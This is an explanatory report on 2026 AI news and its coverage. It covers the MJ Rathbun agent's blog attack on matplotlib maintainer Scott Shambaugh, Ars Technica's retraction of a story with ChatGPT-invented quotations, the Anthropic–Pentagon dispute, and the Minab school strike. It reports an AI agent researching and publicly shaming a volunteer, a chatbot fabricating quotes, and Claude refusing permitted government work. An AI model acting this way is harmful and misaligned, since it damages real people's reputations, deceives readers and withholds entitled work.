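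The alarming stories had less support than the debunkings. To report that the agents were plotting, a journalist needed evidence that agents had written the posts without human prompting and that there was a plan. The alarming stories had neither. The debunkers had real evidence of inflated numbers, owners with a vested interest and at least one invented post, and they were right that the screenshots were not reliable evidence of what AI systems want. But they treated the possibility that a person had written a post as proof that one had. Stewart's description to the Associated Press holds up best: a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on a subject that a human had chosen.

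Some safety researchers still found the posts worrying. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* described "troubling patterns" and said that agents decide autonomously whether to post. Alexander suggested asking instead whether the posts had real causes and real effects, such as whether a bot religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath delays its members' work for their owners once a week. After the first weekend his verdict was "not too real yet". His answer would have had to be different for the agent that published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh that same month, because the attack could harm a real person's reputation.

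## The agent that attacked a programmer, and the retracted Ars Technica story, February 2026

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, downloaded about 130 million times a month. On 10 February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the library's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. By the next morning, the account's blog had a post calling him insecure and prejudiced. The account belonged to an AI agent, and reporters had to work out how much of the attack was a person's doing. Ars Technica, a technology site, got that question roughly right but attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written.

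### The rejected code

Willison (2026) noted that week that the agent's proposal answered a request for help labeled "Good first issue". Matplotlib's maintainers reserve these easy tasks for beginners. Shambaugh had written this one up and run the speed tests himself, which took longer than making the change would have. The project also requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for any contribution.

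The blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", ran to about 1,100 words. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* says the agent searched his past contributions for evidence that he was a hypocrite, looked for personal information about him on the web and presented invented details as fact. The post accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom" from competition. A second post urged readers to "fight back" against gatekeepers, and an apology followed some hours after the first post.

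NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* mentioned that the code was meant to improve speed by about 36 per cent, which made the rejection look unreasonable. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. The attack still persuaded some people, and Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its blog.

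### Who was running MJ Rathbun?

In his first post, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely" no human had told the agent to attack him. He knew nothing yet about this agent's owner and based this on how people use OpenClaw, the assistant behind many of the agents on Moltbook. Owners often start an OpenClaw agent and then leave it alone for days.

Robert Lehmann, who had seen Shambaugh's appeal for help, then showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. Hardly anyone could keep up that schedule by hand, so the record is good evidence that a program was running the account. It is much weaker evidence that the agent chose to attack him on its own, because an operator can direct a running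 agent with a single message. Shambaugh accepted that the operator might have ordered the attack.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published, calling the project "a kind of social experiment". They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to blog often and to set its own reminders. When it reported a comment from another programmer, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, though one line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

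The operator also supplied the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get past its safety training, and he found none. OpenClaw lets agents edit their own personality files, so he could not tell how much of this one the operator had written and how much the agent had added.

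Shambaugh put the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, 20 per cent that an operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI. He cited the speed of the research, the apology and the absence of further attacks as evidence of autonomy. The operator's writing also looked different from the agent's, including the shape of the apostrophes. But the operator was anonymous, had reason to play down their role and could have made up the whole file.

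These odds are an informed guess, and they rest partly on a misread figure. Shambaugh cited the 54 per cent figure from the Tsinghua University study as evidence that a human was posing as the agent. He treated it as a measure of people posing as bots on Moltbook, but it only counted accounts that posted irregularly.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator had deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Unless the operator kept a copy, the deletion also removed the logs that could have settled the matter.

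Shambaugh was the main source for nearly every news story, and he was less careful at the top of his posts than further down. He opened all four with a summary in which the agent "autonomously wrote and published" the attack, including the post in which he gave this explanation a 75 per cent chance. A reporter who relied on that summary would have stated as fact what Shambaugh considered only probable.

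### How reporters handled the claim of autonomy

The Wall Street Journal interviewed Shambaugh, and MishTalk's *AI Bot Gets Mad at Human for Rejecting its Code* reproduces much of the Journal's story. The reporters called the bot "apparently autonomous" and wrote that it was not clear "who—if anyone" had given it its mission, which was a fair account of the evidence. But the headline was "When AI Bots Start Bullying Humans, Even Silicon Valley Gets Rattled", and the article described the episode as "unexpected AI aggression". It then turned to OpenAI's plans for erotica, a researcher's resignation over advertising and possible layoffs among programmers, none of which involved MJ Rathbun.

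The Journal also reported Shambaugh's view that the risk of rogue AIs threatening or blackmailing people was no longer theoretical. The comparison with blackmail isn't exact, because a blackmailer threatens to reveal something unless the victim gives in, whereas this agent published its accusations straight away. It did put public pressure on a volunteer to accept its code, which is serious in itself.

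*The Scott Shambaugh Situation Clarifies How Dumb We Are Acting* (2026), a software engineer's blog post, proposed a corrected headline for the Journal that began "Software Engineer Responsible for Bullying, Due to Irresponsible Use of AI". This version includes the person whom the Journal's headline left out. But when the post appeared on 13 February, the public did not know who the agent's operator was or what they did for a living.

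Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* gave better grounds for suspecting that a person was involved. Its reporter found an earlier post on the agent's blog that was plainly a template, with unfilled blanks such as "[main point]". Gizmodo concluded that someone had directed the agent to write many hyperbolic posts. The operator later confirmed part of this, saying they had told the agent to blog frequently. That doesn't show that anyone told it to attack a named person.

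404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gave the most cautious account. Its reporter had written to Shambaugh and to an address that seemed to belong to the agent's account, but got no reply. He wrote that there was "no way of knowing" whether MJ Rathbun was an agent acting autonomously or a human pretending to be one. Shambaugh's record of the account's activity soon made a human impostor unlikely, but it is still unknown whether the operator ordered the attack.

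Short news items could stay accurate by adding one adverb. The Register wrote in its headline that a bot "seemingly shames" a developer, and Mossdorf wrote in *WTF*, an article for the German site heise, that the bot had "apparently" published the post. NDTV stated as fact that the agent "responded angrily", and credited its account of the rejection to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies internet policy, suspected that the Journal's story was part of a public relations campaign by Anthropic. It asked whether the agent had submitted its code to a real project or a simulated one, whether anyone could see the blog post, and whether Shambaugh had been part of an experiment. The group could have answered most of these questions in a few minutes by reading the GitHub thread and the two blogs, which were public. The Journal had contributed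 to the confusion by putting a large picture of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the middle of the article.

The project also made a more serious argument, that in its experience, evidence that an AI acted autonomously disappears once researchers disclose the exact instructions they gave it. MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md is a partial test of this. The file partly explains the combative tone, as the project would expect, but it contains no instruction to attack anyone, and no such instruction has been found elsewhere.

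Shambaugh thought the precise degree of autonomy mattered little to the rest of the public. Either someone had found a cheap and almost untraceable way to harass people, or software had attacked a person who stood in its way. The two are much the same for a victim, and the operator is responsible for both. But only an attack that nobody ordered is evidence of what agents do when left alone, and the story became front-page news because of the claim that this agent had acted on its own.

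The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* has "Allegedly" in its title, which suits the evidence. But it lists matplotlib, a charting library, and GitHub, a website, among the implicated AI systems. Its summary says that the operator was not identified, which is true in that their name is unknown, but it omits the operator's account of events, even though the entry links to the post that contains it.

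### The quotations Shambaugh never wrote

Ars Technica published *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* on the afternoon of Friday 13 February. Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, shared the byline with Kyle Orland, its senior gaming reporter. They handled the question of autonomy better than most. They reminded readers that an agent is a software tool and that a person must have instructed it at some point. They then considered both whether the operator had ordered the attack and whether the agent had produced it without explicit direction.

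Edwards explained on the social network Bluesky how the story came to misquote Shambaugh. He first tried to use an AI tool on Shambaugh's blog post, but the tool would not process it, according to Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) describes this tool as experimental and based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Edwards then pasted the post into ChatGPT and got a paraphrase, which he put into the story as Shambaugh's own words without checking it against the blog. He said he had been ill that day and rushing to finish.

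The story attributed three passages, six sentences in all, to Shambaugh's blog, but none of them appears there. They are plausible because they stay close to his subject. He had described himself as a "supply chain gatekeeper", and the first invented passage is about maintainers as gatekeepers. But the paraphrase lost his tone. He wrote in the real post that "the appropriate emotional response is terror", while the Ars version has him observe in measured terms that false content "can become part of a persistent public record".

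Shambaugh noticed the fake quotations when he read the story. Ars had never contacted him, although he had spoken to several other reporters. He wrote on his blog that the quotations "never existed" and asked for a correction and an explanation. His site blocks AI programs, so he guessed that a chatbot had been unable to open the page and had made something up. By Edwards's account this was wrong, because ChatGPT had the text of the post. A chatbot can therefore invent quotations even when it has the source.

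### The retraction and the dismissal

Accounts differ on when Ars withdrew the story. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says it came down two days after publication, which would be Sunday 15 February. 404 Media, writing that Sunday, says Ars pulled it "later that Friday". A reader's comment under Shambaugh's second post supports the Friday date. It quotes an Ars staff member's message on the site's forum, which said that Ars had pulled the story and would probably have no more to report until Monday, "given that it's Friday afternoon".

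The story therefore came down on Friday 13 February, within hours of going up. TheWrap seems to have treated the withdrawal and Sunday's editor's note as one event. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* also dates a short retraction notice to that Friday. The notice may have gone up later, since 404 Media found only an error page at the story's address on Sunday.

Edwards had asked for the story to be taken down, according to TheWrap, and he said Orland had played no part in the error. In Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher acknowledged "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called them a serious failure of the site's standards. Fisher also apologised to Shambaugh. A review of recent work had found no other cases.

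The short notice was much vaguer, saying only that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh objected that readers would think the attack itself had not happened, and he said some already did. He asked Ars to restore the text and say exactly what was wrong with it. Still, he saw the episode as an example of accountability working. Ars had a reputation to protect and its readers knew whom to blame, whereas nobody could say who was running MJ Rathbun.

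On 27 February Ars told readers that it had finished its review and promised a guide to how it uses AI. It declined to discuss personnel, but Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that Ars had dismissed Edwards. The OECD's monitor dates its entry for the dismissal 3 March, more than two weeks after the false quotations appeared, so anyone counting incidents by entry date would put this one in March instead of February.

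### Why the policy did not prevent the error

Ars is a specialist outlet that had warned for years about relying too heavily on AI tools, and the reporter responsible covered AI full time. Its written policy, as Fisher described it, forbids publishing AI-generated material unless the site labels it and is using it as a demonstration. Edwards believed he was following that rule because he and Orland had written the article themselves. But a ban on publishing AI text does not stop a reporter from publishing it when he thinks the text in his notes came from a human. To prevent that, a rule would have to cover the notes as well, for instance by requiring reporters to copy every quotation directly from its source.

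Editors have also published AI-made errors from outside contributors. In August 2025 Wired, Business Insider and other publications took down articles by a supposed freelance writer, according to the OECD's *Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist* (2025). The articles appeared to be AI-generated and contained fake quotations and unverifiable sources. The mistake at Ars was probably harder to suspect than this deception, because nobody there was trying to deceive anyone.

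Techdirt blamed ordinary human error and the unrealistic output that such sites demand of badly paid writers. Illness and haste explain why Edwards did not check the three passages against their source, but the check would have taken only a few seconds. All three were supposed to come from one public blog post, which he had already copied into ChatGPT. Searching that page for any of the six sentences would have shown that it wasn't there.

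## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, as reported and as documented

In January and February 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department argued over what the military could do with Claude. Much of what the public learned came from anonymous sources. Anthropic then sued, and the lawsuits put private emails, internal memoranda and sworn statements on the public record. Readers can therefore check the anonymous stories against documents, which is rarely possible in AI news. The documents partly support the three best-known stories, but not the details that made them news.

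### From a contract to a ban

The fullest dated account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

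On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, kept exchanging draft wording by email. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how he could have meant both threats, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second as essential.

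Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted on X that he was directing his department to make the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press article *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

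Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed a memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

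### What the two limits covered

A usage policy lists what a developer's customers agree not to do. Anthropic has a public policy and had a looser one for the military, which the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon accepted. The looser policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. When the Guardian reported in February that the military had used Claude in Venezuela, it said Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for violent ends, weapons development or surveillance. A reader could easily have concluded that the Pentagon had broken those terms, but they came from the public policy, and the military policy applied.

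Both policies are written terms, not technical controls. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the military policy through the software or see how the Pentagon was using the model, so the limits worked only as a promise. Separately, a model's training can make it refuse requests that a contract allows. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, met such refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly, although Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem and nothing in the record suggested malice. News stories tend to call both written terms and trained refusals "guardrails", so readers can't tell that in the negotiations the Pentagon wanted different written terms, not a different model.

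A use of AI is lawful if no law forbids it, and permitted if the supplier's terms allow it. Anthropic argued that AI makes surveillance possible in ways that "existing law was not written to address", so a use could be lawful and still be the kind of mass surveillance it wanted to prevent. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, wrote that the government "could accept no restrictions", which makes the Pentagon sound more lawless than it was. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for "every LAWFUL purpose", so legal restrictions would have remained. He objected to a private company adding its own restrictions.

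Short accounts also described the limit on weapons imprecisely. Constantin called it a limit on "autonomous weapons" and Huamani mentioned "autonomous armed drones", which could include a drone that flies itself but waits for a person to approve each shot. Anthropic objected to lethal force used without a human decision, so the limit doesn't apply if Claude ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike. This is a weaker protection than it sounds, because an officer with a long list and little time may approve whatever the software suggests. The reason Anthropic gave for the limit was that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, not that such weapons are wrong in general. In March, critics blamed Claude for a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which again raised the question of which decisions people had made and which the software had made.

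Finally, reporters had to distinguish between the threatened designation, the announced one and the formal one within eight days. Hegseth's post on 27 February barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The formal document that Lin reviewed excluded Anthropic only from supplying certain national security systems. The government later conceded that no statute supported the wider ban, but Hegseth never withdrew the post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, afraid or confused about what it meant for them.

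Huamani dates the designation to February, when strictly speaking Hegseth had only ordered it. This is at most a small error, since Lin thought it "a close call" whether his post was already a final decision. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, accurately reported in April that the label stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

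OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" language and said it had secured limits much like Anthropic's. The day after the ban, it published extracts from the agreement. The weapons clause barred using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. That adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules. Its policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not forbid autonomous weapons altogether.

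The first version of the surveillance clause also relied on existing law. After several days of criticism, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement, and OpenAI published additional wording saying that the system would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. This was much closer to what Anthropic had asked for, though the word "intentionally" means it does not rule out surveillance that is a by-product of other uses.

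So reporters could cite published text both for the claim that OpenAI had agreed to what Anthropic refused and for the claim that OpenAI had won the same protections. The first claim was better supported on 28 February, but the revision strengthened the second on surveillance. By the following week, a story that cited "the agreement" without saying which version was of little use.

On 4 March The Information, a technology news site, published a memo from Amodei to Anthropic's staff. In it, as quoted by Lin, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "straight up lies". He had a serious point about the first version's wording, but he also ran the company that had just lost the business. Government lawyers later cited the memo as evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted. Lin noted that nothing in the record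 suggested officials had known about it when they made the designation.

### Did the military use Claude to capture Maduro?

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. In mid-February The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a company that sells data software to the armed forces. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used in any particular operation.

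Government documents make the story likely but don't confirm it. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology "during a time of active military operations". The complaint makes sense only if the military was using Claude in some operation. A federal appeals court wrote in an order of 8 April that the department had begun using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

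Neither of these passages names Venezuela. The appeals court's later opinion does, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned but detailed summary. But the judges took the name from media reports that Anthropic had put into the record. A journalist who cites the opinion as confirmation would be counting the same anonymous sources twice.

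What Claude did in the operation is still unknown. "Used in the raid" could mean that it summarised intercepted messages, translated documents or helped to plan the raid, which would be very different stories. Michael's memorandum says that the use Anthropic had questioned was "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, so by the Pentagon's account there was no breach.

### What Anthropic asked about the operation

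The second anonymous claim did more damage to Anthropic. A senior administration official told Axios that the company had asked whether the military used its software in the Maduro raid, and that the question implied Anthropic might disapprove of that use. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

In court, Michael made a version of the claim under his own name. His declaration of 17 March says that an Anthropic executive, whom he does not name, made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. He had no recording or transcript, and he had presumably heard of the comment second hand, since it was made to a supplier. Lin pointed out that the record does not show what the executive was worried about. It could have been whether Claude was good enough for the task, whether the task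 was legal, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. It is also undisputed that, before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

Officials' accounts of the remark became more serious over time. In February, they said someone at Anthropic had asked whether the military used the software. Michael then wrote in his memorandum that "Anthropic leadership" had questioned its use in warfare. He concluded, as Bot Mutiny quotes him, that the episode had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. The difference between the first two accounts could be a matter of wording, but the conclusion is an inference about future sabotage, based on a comment whose content nobody has produced.

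Anthropic's denial also has a weakness. Its lawyers suggested to the appeals court that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, which concedes that something happened. In a more carefully worded public statement on 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations", which does not rule out a question to a supplier. Most likely, an employee did ask something and someone at the other company passed it on as a complaint, but this is a guess that can't be confirmed unless the executive or the supplier describes the conversation.

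Axios printed the official's claim alongside Anthropic's denial, which is about as much as a reporter can do when neither side will provide the actual wording. Readers would still have benefited from knowing that the official was on the side negotiating with Anthropic, and that both sides wanted to look reasonable that month.

### The hypothetical missile

In late February The Washington Post reported a dispute over a meeting between Michael and Amodei. According to an unnamed defence official, Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call Anthropic and they would work it out. Anthropic said this was false, and that it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

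Michael's sworn account is less dramatic than the newspaper story. In his memorandum, he had accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Asked to justify this in court, he described a meeting on 4 December 2025. In his declaration of 24 March, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits. In the passage Lin quotes, there is no mention of a missile or of who spoke for Anthropic. This may or may not be the meeting in the newspaper story.

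Lin read the remark as an offer to make exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the two limits in its usage policy. The company could easily have seen the remark as a concession, while a military that may have minutes to respond could have heard it as an insult. If so, each side may have been honest about how it understood the remark. Even then, the sworn account does not support the official's story, because it leaves out the missile, the detail that made the story alarming.

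The scenario was also a poor test of Anthropic's position, because shooting down a missile is not surveillance and is hard to call lethal autonomous warfare when the target has nobody on board. A reporter could have asked the official which of the two limits would have prevented the use, and whether Anthropic had the technical means to block it. According to undisputed evidence in the case, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Even if Amodei had said exactly what the official claimed, officers facing a real missile would still have had a working model and could have dealt with the contract afterwards.

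### Two designations and two rulings

The two lawsuits concerned separate designations under separate laws, and they produced opposite results. On 28 August the Associated Press reported that a judge had found the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless". Four weeks later Reuters published *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anyone who read only the two headlines would wrongly think that the appeals court had overturned the judge.

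| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Includes "manipulating" a product so as to deny its use |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
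| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

Huamani described the Washington case as "separate and narrower". The description is fair in that the case challenged fewer of the government's actions, but the law behind it gives the government more room to act. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law but held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but decided that they made no difference.

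The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the stated security reasons were a pretext. She relied on the language of the two posts, on a four-page memorandum that Michael finished after Hegseth had announced the result, and on Michael's friendly email. The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. A reporter who writes that "the courts" found retaliation, or found none, omits one court's finding.

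Lin and the appeals court also gave different weight to how Claude works. On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic might well alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim and discussed only future versions of the model. Lin saw these shifting reasons as a sign of pretext. The appeals court considered the concern about future versions sufficient, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new one, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points are technically sound. Anthropic cannot shut Claude off in mid-battle, but the Pentagon would eventually need a newer model, which Anthropic would train. Lin's answer to the concern about future versions was that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it.

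The judges' questions at the hearing in May had suggested how they would rule. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The two formed the majority in September. Lin had already rejected this argument, because every large AI model is a black box and the description gives no reason to single out Anthropic.

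Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary of the kind reporters consult for background, wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary may have left out a "not" by mistake.

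Lin's ruling has limits that headlines had little room for. The main one is that the Pentagon may still drop Claude whenever it likes, which the newsletter Popular AI (2026) did put in its title, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, and expected the rest to follow by the end of that month.

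On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

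So Anthropic entered December 2026 with one designation struck down, another in force and a petition awaiting an answer.

### Principle, veto or publicity

Supporters see Anthropic's refusal as a stand on principle. The best evidence is in the private emails, where Amodei made the same two objections he later made in public. He explained them in detail on 15 January, well before the deadline, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By its own estimate, Anthropic also stood to lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue because of the measures. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs on Anthropic's side, from groups as different as former military leaders, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google.

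The only outside brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump. Its argument deserves more attention than the lack of other supporting briefs suggests. After Lin's ruling, AFPI said a company may decline the government's business, but it should not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. A supplier's limits may also be wise today but foolish under its next chief executive, and the military would have no more say over the new limits than it had over the old ones.

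However, "veto" is too strong a word for a promise that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce, and that the Pentagon could escape by buying from someone else. The department's real problem was that it had come to depend on Claude. Trump allowed six months to replace it, and the work was still unfinished in September. That dependence is a good reason to keep several suppliers or to insist on better terms before signing. It is a weaker reason for the wider ban, which barred a military contractor from using Claude even for its payroll. The accountability argument also depends on the law keeping up with the technology, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law hadn't kept up.

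Michael's memorandum offers a more cynical reading, that Anthropic used the talks for its own "public relations". This reading has some merit. Amodei published a long essay on AI risks in January, gave The New York Times an interview on 12 February and announced his refusal in a public statement. A company that markets itself on safety benefits from being seen to refuse the Pentagon. Government lawyers also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring. But a court had blocked the ban by then, so the figures are weak evidence of what the ban would have cost.

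The government was also appealing to the public. Hegseth told the press that he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars" while his under secretary was still negotiating, and both he and Trump announced the punishment on social media before the paperwork existed. Michael and Amodei each complained in their emails about the "noise" in the news. Some of that noise came from sources neither side had to answer for, and the stories about the raid and the missile both supported the Pentagon's case. Officials had every right to make that case, but they made it anonymously in February, and when Michael had to repeat it under oath in March, he left out the missile.

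## The Iranian school strike blamed on Claude, March 2026

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That morning missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. By mid-March people were asking whether Claude had chosen the school as a target. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the best explanation so far is an old military record that nobody updated. Some of the reporters who corrected the story went too far and cleared AI of blame, although the Pentagon has never disclosed what its software did with that target.

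### The strike and its victims

The Associated Press gave the fullest account of the morning in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the school's staff started calling parents to come and get their children. One father took his son home and heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving. The building was once part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. It became a school more than ten years ago, with its own fence but still inside the base's outer wall.

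*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes the school as next to a Guard missile brigade's compound. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directs the war, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Both descriptions have some basis, but Cooper's makes the mistake sound more excusable.

Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, according to ProPublica. Cooper conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Trump still said "I don't think it was us" on 24 June,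 according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

Early reports gave different death tolls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths on 11 March, and Michigan Public (2026), carrying an NPR report, reported at least 165 a day later. The figures came from several sources.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Details |
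|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, on the day | At least 108 | They thought this was an undercount |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Up from about 150 the day after the strike |
| Iranian officials, in Stewart and Ali | More than 175 | Children and teachers |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | Including 120 schoolchildren |
| Airwars, a London research group | 157 to 168 | 157 names, including 123 children |

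Airwars has the most reliable count, because it spent months identifying individual victims. News outlets differed on the state media's figure. The Associated Press gave 168 as the total, whereas Egypt Independent reported 168 children plus 14 adults. Since Airwars could identify only 123 children, 168 is much more likely to be the total.

### How Claude became a suspect

Claude was already in the news because of the Maduro raid and Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. Trump's order had allowed six months to replace it, so the military was presumably still using it when the bombing began. Cooper then promoted the role of AI in the war, saying in March that "advanced AI tools" helped commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026).

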